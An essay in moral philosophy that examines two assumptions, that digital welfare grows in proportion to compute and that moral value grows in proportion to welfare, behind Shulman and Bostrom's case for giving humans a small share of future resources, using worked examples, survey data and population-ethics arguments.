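# Linear welfare in compute and linear moral value of resources: two claims behind the case for a small human share

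## The argument and the two claims inside it

Digital minds are minds that run on computer hardware instead of in a living brain. Philosophers disagree about whether any exist yet, but some have already begun to ask how a future society should divide its matter, energy and machines between such minds and human beings. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, gave an answer that is hopeful for both sides. They compared three policies:

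- Policy A gives 100% of resources to humans.
- Policy B gives 100% of resources to super-beneficiaries, their term for beings that are superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources.
- Policy C gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

They then made two estimates. The first, the utilitarian estimate, is that policy C is about 99.99% as good as policy B for a total utilitarian, someone who holds that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more total welfare, and that people ought to bring about the best outcome. The second, the human estimate, is that policy C may also be 90% or more as desirable as policy A from an ordinary human perspective. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) repeats the policies and both figures in a list of tentative propositions.

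Without such a compromise, simple utilitarianism would have everyone hand over all resources to digital minds if those minds gained more from them, and let humanity perish once humans were of no further use. The reasoning resembles Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about a "utility monster", a creature that gains more from every sacrifice than the people who make the sacrifice lose. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds might come to resemble it. For example, software copies itself quickly and cheaply, and fast hardware could give a mind thousands of subjective years of life in one calendar year. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, that would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds whenever energy was scarce.

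Policy C avoids that outcome and, on the utilitarian estimate, gives up one part in ten thousand of the value. Shulman and Bostrom therefore find it attractive to make C more likely and both A and B less likely, whether as a hedge against moral error or simply as realpolitik. They think it is easier to describe such a future than to keep it stable once digital minds outnumber and outpace the humans it protects.

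### From compute to welfare to value

The inference from 99.99% of the resources to 99.99% of the value has two steps. Shulman and Bostrom give no derivation alongside the figure, and the inference looks too obvious to need one.

Resources given to digital minds provide compute, which is the amount of computation that a given stock of matter, energy and hardware can run. Compute supports welfare, meaning how well a life or an experience goes for the one who has it. Welfare contributes to moral value, meaning how good an outcome is from an impartial point of view. If *c* (distinct from policy C) is the compute that digital minds receive, *W*(*c*) is the total digital welfare it supports, and *V*(*W*) is the moral value of that welfare, then the value of giving *c* to digital minds is *V*(*W*(*c*)).

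The **welfare claim** is that total digital welfare grows in proportion to the compute given to digital minds, so the inner curve is *W*(*c*) = *wc* for some constant *w*.

The **value claim**, which is about the outer curve, is that each extra unit of total welfare adds the same moral value, however much welfare there already is. If a world without welfare counts as zero, then *V*(*W*) = *kW* for some constant *k*.

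Put the two together and value is *kwc*. Cut *c* by 0.01% and value falls by 0.01%, which is the utilitarian estimate. (The humans in policy C have some welfare too, and a total utilitarian counts it, but Shulman and Bostrom's "approximately" covers so small an addition.)

This notation relies on two simplifications. It treats compute as proportional to resources, so that 99.99% of the matter and energy runs 99.99% of the computation. It also assumes that welfare can be measured and compared across minds, which is far from trivial. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the standard way of constructing a utility function fixes the strength of a preference only relative to the same agent's other preferences. Comparing two agents requires an additional common scale.

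The two claims need different kinds of support. The welfare claim depends on how digital minds work, what engineers can build, and which features of a mind make its life go well. The value claim is an ethical claim about how to add up welfare, so discoveries about hardware could not establish it, and arguments for it could not show how much welfare a given computer produces.

In the utilitarian estimate, Shulman and Bostrom ask how good policy C is *for a total utilitarian*, who accepts the value claim by definition. But even a strict total utilitarian could reject the welfare claim. One who thought that digital welfare rises only with the square root of compute would arrive at a different figure for policy C.

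The existence of super-beneficiaries does not establish the welfare claim. A super-beneficiary gets a great deal of welfare out of a given quantity of resources, while the welfare claim concerns what happens when the quantity changes. A digital mind might be a thousand times as efficient as a human at turning its first unit of compute into welfare, yet gain almost nothing from a second. If the second unit went to a copy of that mind instead, total welfare might double. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, which is close to the welfare claim for the special case of copies.

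An invented example shows how one claim can be true without the other. Suppose that digital minds' compute rises from one unit to four. In every row below, the first unit yields 100 units of welfare and 100 units of moral value, but the rows differ in how much the other three units add.

| Which claims hold | Welfare with 1 unit of compute | Welfare with 4 units | Value with 1 unit | Value with 4 units |
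|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| Only the welfare claim | 100 | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| Only the value claim | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Neither | 100 | 1,600 | 100 | 400 |

If only the welfare claim holds, and value rises with the square root of welfare, then four times the compute gives four times the welfare but only twice the value. If only the value claim holds, and welfare rises with the square root of compute, then four times the compute gives twice the welfare and therefore twice the value. The two cases can't be told apart from compute and value alone, although the diminishing returns come from how welfare is valued in the first case and from how minds turn compute into welfare in the second.

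In the bottom row, welfare rises with the square of compute, perhaps because larger minds are disproportionately better off, and value rises with the square root of welfare. These effects cancel, so value is exactly proportional to compute even though both claims are false.

Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage change in an output for a one per cent change in an input. It is 1 when output is proportional to input and ½ for a square-root curve. When one curve feeds another, the elasticities multiply, so the two cases in which only one claim holds each have an overall elasticity of ½ (1 × ½ and ½ × 1), and the bottom row has an overall elasticity of 1 (2 × ½). An elasticity below 1 goes with what people loosely call diminishing returns, where each further unit of input adds less than the one before. The term is clear only when the input and output are specified, because compute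 can have diminishing returns in welfare, and welfare can have diminishing returns in moral value, and a person may believe either without the other.

### The curve behind the human estimate

The human estimate depends on a different relationship, between resources and how well things go for humans. Neither the welfare claim nor the value claim bears on it, because the welfare claim is about digital minds and the value claim is about impartial moral value, whereas an "ordinary human perspective" is presumably that of people who care mainly about their own future and that of other humans.

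This curve has to be very far from proportional. If human benefit grew in proportion to resources, policy C would be only 0.01% as desirable to humans as policy A. For the estimate to hold, a ten-thousandfold increase in the human share, from 0.01% to 100%, must increase human benefit by no more than about a ninth, which is an average elasticity of roughly 0.01 over the whole range. Shulman and Bostrom's reason is that digital minds would make possible wealth many orders of magnitude beyond what exists today, so even a ten-thousandth of it would be a fortune. Judging whether human needs and wants level off at such a fortune requires evidence on what people gain from more resources.

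The phrase "90% as desirable" also needs a zero point and a way of measuring distances above it. For moral value, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, set extinction at zero and measure the rest by gambles. An excellent future is more than twice as good as a modest one if and only if a 50-50 gamble between the excellent future and near-term extinction is better than the modest future for certain. Shulman and Bostrom do not adopt this scale, but on it, policy C is at least 90% as desirable as policy A if a person would take C for certain over a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of extinction. Some people might accept the percentage but not the gamble, or the reverse.

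The compromise therefore depends on both sides losing little, for different reasons. Digital minds give up few resources, and humans benefit little from more resources beyond a certain point.

### How the steps get merged

Derek Parfit had already drawn a similar distinction between the step from resources to welfare and the step from welfare to moral importance in *Equality or Priority?*. There he set out prioritarianism, the view that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is, and wrote, "Just as resources have diminishing marginal utility, so utility has diminishing marginal moral importance." The claim about resources is an empirical generalisation, and Parfit allows that it sometimes fails. The claim about utility is a moral principle that always holds for anyone who accepts it. Parfit's principle concerns how well off each person is, while the value claim concerns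 the total across all minds, so a prioritarian cannot work out the value of an outcome from total welfare alone.

(By "utility" Parfit here means what is called welfare above. *Lessons from economics*, a chapter on what moral philosophers can learn from economists, treats this use of the word as a bad lesson that many of them have already learnt.)

People seem to find the separation hard to keep in mind. Greene and Baron (2001), in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, asked subjects to judge how desirable various distributions of money or life expectancy were, and to rate the utility of individual outcomes. Both the judgments and the ratings were less sensitive to changes at the high end of each scale. Yet when the experimenters described the distributions using the ratings, which already reflected this decline, instead of dollars or years, the subjects' judgments showed an equivalent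 decline again. Greene and Baron think people overextend a sensible rule of thumb about goods. A prioritarian need not accept that diagnosis, since prioritarians think that benefits to the well-off matter less. But the experiment suggests that an intuition against the value claim may actually be an intuition about money.

Writers on the long-term future merge the two claims in a single term. They call a moral view "linear in resources" when doubling the resources, put to their best use, doubles the moral value attained. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the term this way, which is legitimate because they want to know how much of the accessible universe a civilisation must use, and how well, to come close to the best future it could have had. Only the overall relation between resources and moral value matters for that question. They say some 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on a linear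 view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible.

If someone finds that fraction absurd, which claim they should reject depends on how the extra resources would be used. If the other galaxies would hold societies just like the first, it is hard to deny that they would hold proportionally more welfare, so the objection must be to the value claim. If the extra resources would instead make a single mind larger or faster, the natural doubt is whether that mind's welfare would increase in proportion, which is a doubt about the welfare claim. The phrase "linear in resources" covers both cases without distinguishing which claim the argument mainly depends on.

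Some writers separate the two claims. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues that one should have linear returns to happy lives because our universe is only a tiny part of a vast multiverse, but he says explicitly that this is not an argument for linear returns to resources such as money.

More often the two claims appear together, as they did in a March 2025 online forum discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025). One user, OscarD, gave total utilitarianism as an example of a view that is linear in resources, and average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, as an example of one that is not. William MacAskill, a moral philosopher at Oxford, replied that average utilitarianism is also roughly linear if at least one possible individual's well-being is linear in resources, because one would create that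 individual and give it everything.

Both remarks depend on an unstated assumption about how resources translate into welfare. Under total utilitarianism, value is proportional to total welfare, so it is linear in resources only if something like the welfare claim also holds. Average utilitarianism conflicts with the value claim, because adding a person can increase total welfare while lowering the average. On MacAskill's supposition, however, value under average utilitarianism is still linear in resources.

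Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, then questioned whether the phrase was useful. He suggested that if a fixed population received more and more resources, the value of the outcome would presumably be a strictly concave function of those resources, rising but ever less steeply. Doubling the population might double the value, but he was not sure that this amounted to doubling the resources. MacAskill replied that having twice as many people would require twice as many resources. He granted the point about a fixed population at today's level of technology, but thought it might not hold in a future where resources could buy indefinitely longer lives, at least if a person's well-being is proportional to the number of happy years lived.

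Mogensen and MacAskill have different uses of resources in mind. Mogensen considers giving them to people who already exist and who presumably have less and less to gain, while MacAskill considers using them for additional people or additional years. They could therefore both be right, although they appear to disagree about the shape of a single curve. This part of the exchange is only about how much welfare resources can produce, so it doesn't bear on the value claim.

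Mogensen also asked why concavity should matter. He thought the important question was whether some achievable futures are many orders of magnitude better than the one we are heading for, which could be true even if value levelled off, as long as it levelled off high enough. MacAskill agreed in principle, but said that people who believe in a ceiling on value do so because of common-sense intuition, which would put the ceiling so low that a flourishing civilisation confined to the solar system would already be more than halfway to it. A view on which moral value cannot exceed some limit, whatever the resources, is called a bounded view. Most people who find such a view attractive doubt that the happiness of the trillionth happy society would add as much value as that of the first. They do not suppose that the society would be less happy. Their doubt is therefore about the value claim, which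 Mogensen and MacAskill had begun discussing without changing their vocabulary.

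## Does digital welfare grow in proportion to computation?

Extra compute can make a digital mind faster, make it larger, or run more minds. Its owners might also use it for something that benefits no mind, so it may support less welfare than it could.

### One mind with more compute

The simplest way for a digital mind to use more compute is to run faster. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to run at great speeds, which is plausible because computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire. A mind that doubles its speed experiences two subjective years in one calendar year. If the second year is as good as the first, its welfare doubles too.

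Shulman and Bostrom think the gains would be close to linear at low speeds. They cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that doubling a mind's speed would take close to twice the hardware budget, up to speeds well beyond the human level. Nearer the limits of technology, each further increase in speed costs more. Part of that rising cost comes from turning resources into compute, since very fast hardware may perform fewer operations for the same energy, but either way the same budget buys less extra speed.

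This reasoning measures welfare by subjective time, which Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and felt duration*, thinks is a mistake. He grants that a pain is worse the longer it lasts, but denies that it is worse merely because it *feels* longer, if its intensity and clock duration stay the same. Beliefs about duration clearly don't matter in themselves, since someone who is in pain for six minutes and thinks it was five is no better off for the error. Mogensen considers two other accounts of what makes a pain feel longer. On the first, time seems to slow down when thoughts speed up relative to outside events, which would explain why survivors of car crashes and earthquakes report seeing things in slow motion. Mogensen replies that a pain is no worse just because the sufferer's thoughts and memories are faster. On the second, experience comes in discrete frames, like a film, and an event feels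 longer when it takes up more of them. He concludes that this wouldn't make a pain worse either.

If he is right and clock time is the measure instead, a mind that runs a thousand times faster uses a thousand times the compute for no additional welfare. But a single processor could then divide its time among a thousand minds, each running at a thousandth of the usual speed, and each would still get a full year's welfare every year. Total welfare could rise this way without any extra computation until the memory ran out or the minds became too slow to have experiences. Anyone who finds that absurd has some reason to go back to subjective time, or to look for a measure that doesn't depend on either kind of duration. Mogensen leaves that last option open and does not commit to clock time.

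Size is harder to assess than speed, because nobody knows which features of a mind determine how much welfare it can have. If pleasure comes from many small components that each contribute separately, as columns of cells in the human cortex conceivably do, a mind with twice as many components could have twice the welfare. If pleasure comes instead from interactions between components of two different kinds, doubling the number of each kind quadruples the number of possible pairs, and welfare might grow with the square of size. But many of those pairs may never interact, and a larger mind may have a smaller fraction of its components active at any time, in which case welfare could easily grow more slowly than size. It might even stop growing once a mind has whatever consciousness requires.

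Another argument suggests that welfare could grow exponentially with the size of a mind. Surgeons sometimes disconnect one half of a child's brain to treat severe epilepsy, and the remaining half can support a mind. If both halves of a healthy brain could do so once separated, it is hard to say which severed nerve fibre would turn one mind into two. One way to avoid this problem is to hold that both minds already existed, overlapping with the whole. Suppose, then, that a mind would remain conscious after losing any 3% of its parts. With 100 parts, it contains 161,700 different subsystems of 97 parts. With 200 parts, it contains about 82 billion subsystems of 194. If each subsystem had its own welfare, and the average did not fall, doubling the size of the mind would multiply its welfare about half a million times. This result seems a better reason to reject counting overlapping subsystems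 separately than to build enormous minds.

None of these possibilities has much evidence behind it, but there is some reason to think the answer depends on what the additional parts do. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of the human cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people appear to be just as aware as people with perfect sight. Using more compute to sharpen a digital mind's vision might therefore add nothing to its capacity for welfare. How the parts are connected seems to matter too. A forum post, *(I am confused about) Non-linear utilitarian scaling*, describes a human brain being divided among a billion microscopic robots that each enjoy following a chemical gradient. Each robot would get about 86 of the brain's 86 billion neurons. If welfare were proportional to the number of neurons, however they were connected, the robots together would have as much welfare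 as the person had, which few people would believe.

The size of mind that produces the most welfare from a given amount of compute depends on how welfare grows with size. Shulman and Bostrom reason that if welfare grows more slowly than the compute a mind needs, the greatest total comes from vast numbers of tiny minds, and insects may already have a far greater combined capacity for welfare than humans. If welfare grows faster, the greatest total comes from a few giant minds. Human-sized minds would be best only if there were some threshold or kink near the human scale, and they find that coincidence a little suspicious.

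### More minds

However welfare scales with computation in one mind, builders can start another mind when more computation would add little to the first mind's welfare. This reply can be called the replication argument. It does not depend on any particular theory of consciousness, and it can be stated precisely.

Let *W*(*C*) now stand for the greatest total welfare that *C* units of compute could support, whatever the number and design of the minds. Take two stocks of compute, *a* and *b*. Someone who has both can put *a* to its best use and, separately, put *b* to its best use. If the separate runs count separately and welfare adds across minds, the result is at least *W*(*a*) + *W*(*b*). There may be some better way to use the two stocks together, so

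*W*(*a* + *b*) ≥ *W*(*a*) + *W*(*b*).

Mathematicians call a function with this property superadditive. Fekete's lemma, which the Hungarian-Israeli mathematician Michael Fekete proved in 1923, then gives the long-run behaviour. For compute in whole units, welfare per unit, *W*(*C*)/*C*, tends to its highest possible value as *C* grows. (Strictly, it tends to the least upper bound, which it may approach without reaching, and which may be infinite.)

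Suppose the best use of a quantity of compute *m* yields welfare *W*(*m*). A much larger stock can run as many copies of that arrangement as will fit, with the remainder left idle. The remainder is always smaller than *m*, so it becomes a negligible fraction of the stock as the stock grows, and welfare per unit of compute either gets arbitrarily close to *W*(*m*)/*m* or exceeds it. This holds for every choice of *m*, including those for which welfare per unit is as high as it can get.

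If welfare per unit of compute has a finite upper limit *L*, total welfare is approximately *LC* once *C* is large, so the welfare claim is approximately true of the best use of compute. If there is no upper limit, because larger minds always do better, welfare grows faster than compute and the welfare claim understates the growth. The argument rules out only the case that sceptics usually have in mind, where each further unit of compute adds less and less to the best achievable total.

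An invented example shows how this happens even when every mind has steeply diminishing returns. Suppose that a digital mind needs 100 units of compute just to exist, and that its welfare is the square root of whatever it gets beyond that. A mind with *x* units then has √(*x* − 100) units of welfare. With 20,000 units of compute to divide equally, the possibilities include these:

| Compute per mind | Number of minds | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
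|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 160 | 5 | 800 |
| 200 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 141 | 141 |

The best size for a mind is 200 units, twice what it needs just to run. No division of the compute, equal or unequal, produces more total welfare, because a mind with *x* units never has more than *x*/20 units of welfare. (Squaring both sides of this inequality and rearranging gives (*x* − 200)² ≥ 0, which is always true.) A mind's welfare grows proportionally faster than its compute until it reaches 200 units, because the 100 units it needs just to run become a smaller part of its total. After that, its welfare grows proportionally more slowly than its compute.

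So neither of Shulman and Bostrom's two hypotheses about size holds throughout, and the best size for a mind is somewhere in the middle. It would be surprising if that size matched the human brain, because nothing links the overhead of running a digital mind to the size of a human one. Without that overhead, smaller minds would always be better in this example, and the best arrangement would give every mind as little compute as possible.

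Doubling the compute now doubles the number of minds and the total welfare, although doubling a single mind's compute would multiply its welfare by only about 1.4. Twenty million units would support 100,000 minds. If humans kept 0.01% of that compute, there would be ten fewer minds and 0.01% less welfare, which matches the utilitarian estimate for policy C.

Welfare is less closely proportional to compute when the stock is small. With 300 units, the best achievable total is about 14.1 instead of the 15 that proportionality would give, whether one mind or two share the compute. With 100 units or fewer, there is no welfare. With 2,100 units, the shortfall is only about 0.1%. The amount of compute needed for approximate proportionality therefore depends on the size of the best arrangement, which need not be a single mind. If digital minds do best in communities of a million friends, builders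 must replicate the whole community. If the best mind required the output of a whole galaxy, nobody with less than several galaxies could expect the welfare claim to be even roughly right.

### Testing the premises

The argument fails if the number of minds cannot grow. If a law limits the population in the example to 100, total welfare is still 1,000 with 20,000 units of compute. With 80,000 units, each mind gets 800, and total welfare is about 2,650 instead of the 4,000 it would reach if the population could grow. As compute grows further, the elasticity of welfare approaches ½, the same as for a single mind.

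Such a limit is plausible. Shulman and Bostrom discuss reproductive permits and quotas, because minds that copy themselves freely could bankrupt a welfare system or win every election. But a fixed population might still benefit from more compute by running faster. If subjective time is the right measure of welfare, welfare would rise nearly in proportion to compute until the minds approached the limits of their hardware, then flatten. The disagreement between Mogensen and MacAskill about fixed populations depends on the same point.

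Running the same mind a second time might also add no welfare. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asked whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. He defended the first view, which he called Duplication, over the second, which he called Unification. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would create no additional pain, so there would be no reason to avoid it on hedonistic grounds, which count only pleasure and pain.

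Unification has even stranger implications if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thought the cosmological data made quite likely. Random processes would then almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere, regardless of what anyone does here. Under Unification, nobody could cause any pain or pleasure, because every possible experience would already exist. Nobody could learn much from observation either. If the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, a few observers in an infinite universe will still get a reading of 3.1. A reading of 2.7 is good evidence only because far more observers get it, and Unification removes that difference by counting each type of experience once.

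These arguments rely on the unwelcome consequences of rejecting Duplication, which a determined opponent could accept or try to avoid in some other way. Bostrom found only one explicit opponent in print, the philosopher Zuboff, whose larger conclusion was that all conscious life contains only one person. Most people will find Duplication easier to accept than the consequences of rejecting it.

Even on Duplication, more hardware does not automatically mean more runs. Bostrom imagined a conscious computer made of copper wire and asked when splitting every wire lengthwise would turn it into two computers. The second stream of experience must begin when insulation goes between the two halves, because only then could each half have processed different inputs on its own. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle changes nothing, and moving the halves apart once they no longer interact changes nothing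 important. An engineer who doubled each tiny component, but joined the outputs again before the next one, would use twice the hardware and still run one mind.

Shiller (2025) points out in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* that the clusters of processors that run large language models often interweave the computations for many different conversations. Even if each conversation would give rise to consciousness when run alone, it is unclear what follows when they are interwoven. This makes it hard to count the minds in a present-day data centre. It is less of a problem for the replication argument, which concerns the best use of compute and so leaves builders free to keep the runs apart.

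They could also avoid the dispute over exact copies by making each mind slightly different. Forty independent yes-or-no differences are enough to distinguish a trillion minds. The objection therefore threatens the argument only if it also applies to minds that are similar but not identical.

The forum post about neurons considers this extension. Its author first imagines a god who rewinds a deterministic universe and replays someone's worst ten minutes, and wonders whether the replay does any further harm. The author then imagines a science-fiction transporter that leaves the original person alive for a moment after making a copy. To the author, killing one of the two seems acceptable after a tiny fraction of a nanosecond but much worse after a full day, as if the two had gradually come to count separately. On this view, a population's total welfare would grow in proportion to its numbers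 only if its members were sufficiently different.

The author then abandons this view because it seems to conflict with ordinary reasoning about risk. If a gamble pays off in 99 of 100 parallel worlds, those 99 worlds may be almost identical, and discounting them for their similarity would undermine multiplying the value of an outcome by its probability. This argument would not settle the matter for someone who doubts that unrealised possibilities are existing copies. They can give an outcome a 99% chance without believing in 99 worlds where it happens, so they could discount similar minds that exist together and still weigh possibilities by their probability.

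The rewind and transporter cases mix up two objections. One is that the replay contains no second experience, which would be a reason to doubt the welfare claim. The other is that the second experience is real and just as bad for its subject, but adds less to how bad the outcome is. Someone who makes this second objection accepts the welfare claim and rejects the value claim.

Digital minds might also need things that compute cannot supply, such as robot bodies or the company of living humans, and these could run short. Energy and hardware are not separate inputs here, because compute already means what a given stock of them can run. Economists would not expect a factory to double its output by doubling its machines but not its workers. Similarly, if two digital populations had to share one supply of human friends, their total welfare might be less than the sum of what each would have with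 the whole supply to itself. Shulman and Bostrom think virtual substitutes would usually be available, and that digital minds could easily have close analogues of sensory pleasure, love, knowledge, social connection and achievement in virtual reality. If so, these shortages would limit the welfare only of minds that will not accept substitutes.

Some goods are scarce however many resources there are. One of Shulman and Bostrom's examples of a limit on human enjoyment is the pleasure of outranking others, and a society that doubles its population still has only one first place. If it split into two societies that knew nothing of each other, each would have its own. So relative position undermines the replication argument only if the minds compare themselves with everyone who exists, or if something prevents their separation. Designers could also create minds that do not care about rank. Like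 the shortage of human friends, competition for rank is a good reason to expect diminishing returns in some particular population, but a weaker reason to expect them in the best population someone could build.

### What the compute will actually produce

Nobody has measured the welfare of a digital mind, so the only evidence on what will happen is forecasts. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds especially likely or important.

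They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human. Participants were to suppose that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how many years would then pass before all digital minds together matched the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans.

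| Humans matched | Median answer | Mean, without those who answered "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The gap between the medians and the means comes from a small number of participants who expected growth to take centuries or longer. (For the medians, Caviola and Saad treated "never" as 10,000 years.)

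These figures do not test the welfare claim, because they combine growth in compute with each participant's assumptions about how much welfare it supports. Taken at face value, the medians imply that collective capacity grows about tenfold a year as it rises from the equivalent of a million humans to a billion, and about fourfold a year after that. One argument in the written replies was that effective compute would grow more than tenfold a year. It also assumed that a digital mind would need about as much computation as a human brain, roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a trillion minds would need 10²⁷. That calculation takes for granted that a trillion times the compute runs a trillion minds. Other participants expected slower growth because of shortages of energy or capital, government limits, or a lack of demand for digital minds.

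Welfare *capacity* is also different from welfare, since a mind with a great capacity can be very happy or very miserable. Participants were asked to rate the net welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4, and about a fifth expected the total to be negative. Some feared that training would be painful, or that developers would optimise for usefulness and neglect welfare. If they are right, welfare could at first be proportional to compute but negative, so that each additional data centre would lower the total.

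Caviola and Saad also asked what share of digital welfare would belong, after those ten years, to minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a human. The most common answer was 0%, the median was 7.5% and the mean was 23.1%. Some participants doubted that such minds would have a large share because welfare might grow more slowly than computational power. A more powerful mind might behave in more sophisticated ways, or distinguish more finely between similar states, without being able to feel proportionally better or worse. Others thought there would be little commercial reason to build such a mind. Some participants reasoned that even a few such minds could account for nearly all welfare, which may help to explain why the mean is so far above the median.

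Caviola and Saad call these minds super-beneficiaries, meaning minds with an enormous capacity for welfare, whereas Shulman and Bostrom define the term by efficiency. A digital mind with a human's capacity for welfare that ran on a thousandth of the energy would be a super-beneficiary for Shulman and Bostrom but not for Caviola and Saad. The low median therefore gives little reason to doubt that digital minds will be efficient. It is consistent with the forecast of rapid collective growth if most participants expected compute to go to many minds of moderate size, as it does in the replication argument.

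People may not want that many minds. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) estimated the number of digital minds up to 2050. Shiller counted systems by outward traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, and left open whether they would be conscious. For one estimate, Shiller predicted how many people will adopt each possible use, from virtual friends and therapists to robot pets and replacements for office workers, and added up the results. For the other, Shiller projected the supply of AI chips and estimated how many minds a small part of it could run.

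The estimate based on uses has a median of about 250 million digital minds in 2035 and about 870 million in 2045. The moderate projection based on chips gives about 530 million and 2.2 billion, assuming that only 0.01% of the available compute goes to digital minds and that each needs about as much as Llama-2 7B, a small language model. Larger minds would lower the chip-based estimates, and the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Still, 0.01% of compute would more than meet the median demand, so Shiller concludes that compute is unlikely to be a hard limit. The number of digital minds will depend more on whether people want personable machines and feel comfortable with them.

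If that is right, doubling the world's compute over the next few decades might hardly change the welfare of digital minds. Shiller estimates that a virtual friend would be active for about six hours a week. Its owner would not have time to talk more, so cheaper chips would not lengthen the conversation by much. The extra compute could go to scientific research, climate simulations, or services that are already so good that users would not notice an improvement. Some of it might run digital minds in environments of their own, but Shiller regards the use of excess compute as one of the main uncertainties. The number of digital minds is also a poor guide to their welfare, because the most numerous minds in these projections, such as characters in simulations, would probably lack robust, continuous lives.

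None of this counts directly against the utilitarian estimate for policy C, which concerns resources that digital minds have already received. A shortage of human customers would no longer limit their numbers. Their use of the resources would depend on their own aims and on competition between them. Shulman and Bostrom describe one unattractive possibility, in which digital minds multiply until their wages only just cover the cost of running them.

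In the worked example, minds that each ran on only 101 units of compute would have one unit of welfare each. A stock of 20,000 units would support 198 of them, for a total welfare of 198 instead of 1,000. Doubling the compute would still double the number of minds and their total welfare, so the welfare claim would hold even for this crowded population with very little welfare per mind.

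## Views on which extra welfare adds less and less value

The strongest reason to accept the value claim is probably that a good life seems no less good when other good lives exist elsewhere. If astronomers discovered a distant galaxy full of happy people, few parents would conclude that their own child's happiness had become less important.

The principle behind this thought is separability, which Tarsney and Thomas (2024) define precisely in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. (An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others.) A view is separable if, for any populations *X* and *Y* and any third population *Z* added to both, *X* with *Z* is better than *Y* with *Z* exactly when *X* is better than *Y*. Anyone choosing between *X* and *Y* can therefore ignore *Z*. Total utilitarianism is separable because *Z* adds the same welfare to both totals. In effect, it evaluates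 each part of the world independently and adds up the results.

Giving up separability can make the value of a new life depend on how well off everyone else is, including people who died long ago. The philosopher Jeff McMahan raised this objection to average utilitarianism in 1981. Parfit later used ancient Egypt as the example, and philosophers now call it the Egyptology objection. On average utilitarianism, a couple would need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were to tell whether having a happy child would make the world better.

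Separability does not establish the value claim by itself. As Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, point out, it leads, given some standard assumptions, to a family of views on which value is a sum with one term for each person:

*V* = *f*(*w*₁) + *f*(*w*₂) + …

(The assumptions are that every two outcomes are comparable, that it doesn't matter which person has which level of welfare, that making someone better off and nobody worse off is an improvement, and that tiny changes in welfare never cause sudden jumps in the ranking.)

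Total utilitarianism is the member of this family with *f*(*w*) = *w*. Critical-level utilitarianism has *f*(*w*) = *w* − *c*, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds the critical level *c*. If *c* is 2, one life with 10 units of welfare adds 8 units of value, while ten lives with 1 unit each subtract 10, even though both options add the same total welfare. Critical-level utilitarians therefore accept separability but reject the value claim.

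On every view in the family, a million people with the same welfare contribute a million times as much value as one of them. So the thought about the distant galaxy supports the claim that value is proportional to the number of lives. The value claim also requires that a unit of welfare count the same whoever receives it, and whether it benefits an existing person or comes with a new one.

A sceptic can also question the original thought. The discovery doesn't make the child's life any worse for the child, but the value claim also requires that the life add just as much to the goodness of the whole outcome. The main rivals to total utilitarianism accept the first point, which is about welfare, and reject the second, although they disagree about where the diminishing returns in moral value begin.

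### A ceiling on the value of total welfare

The simplest rival view makes value a function of total welfare, *V* = *f*(*T*), where *f* rises less and less steeply towards a ceiling. For example, suppose one unit of *T* is the welfare of a flourishing solar system, and *f*(*T*) = 100*T*/(*T* + 1). One such system is worth 50, nine are worth 90 and ninety-nine are worth 99. The second system adds about 17 units, and the hundredth adds about 0.01.

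People usually come to think that extra welfare adds less and less value by considering gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live in or near our solar system at any one time, all of them free and wonderfully happy. If value is linear in resources, it would be better to give up that future for a 0.001% chance of a near-best one, with extinction otherwise. This conclusion doesn't follow if total value has a low enough upper limit.

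The obvious objection is that the hundredth solar system is as good for its inhabitants as the first was, yet on this view its value depends on 99 other places that they may never hear of. A defender can reply that this is worth accepting to avoid absurd gambles, but must then say which welfare *T* includes. If *T* covers the whole universe, everything humanity could do may change it by only a relatively small amount, and value would be nearly linear over that range. If *T* covers only the difference that humanity makes, the view ignores identical lives elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a view of this kind violates stochastic dominance. It can rank option A above option B even though B has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some.

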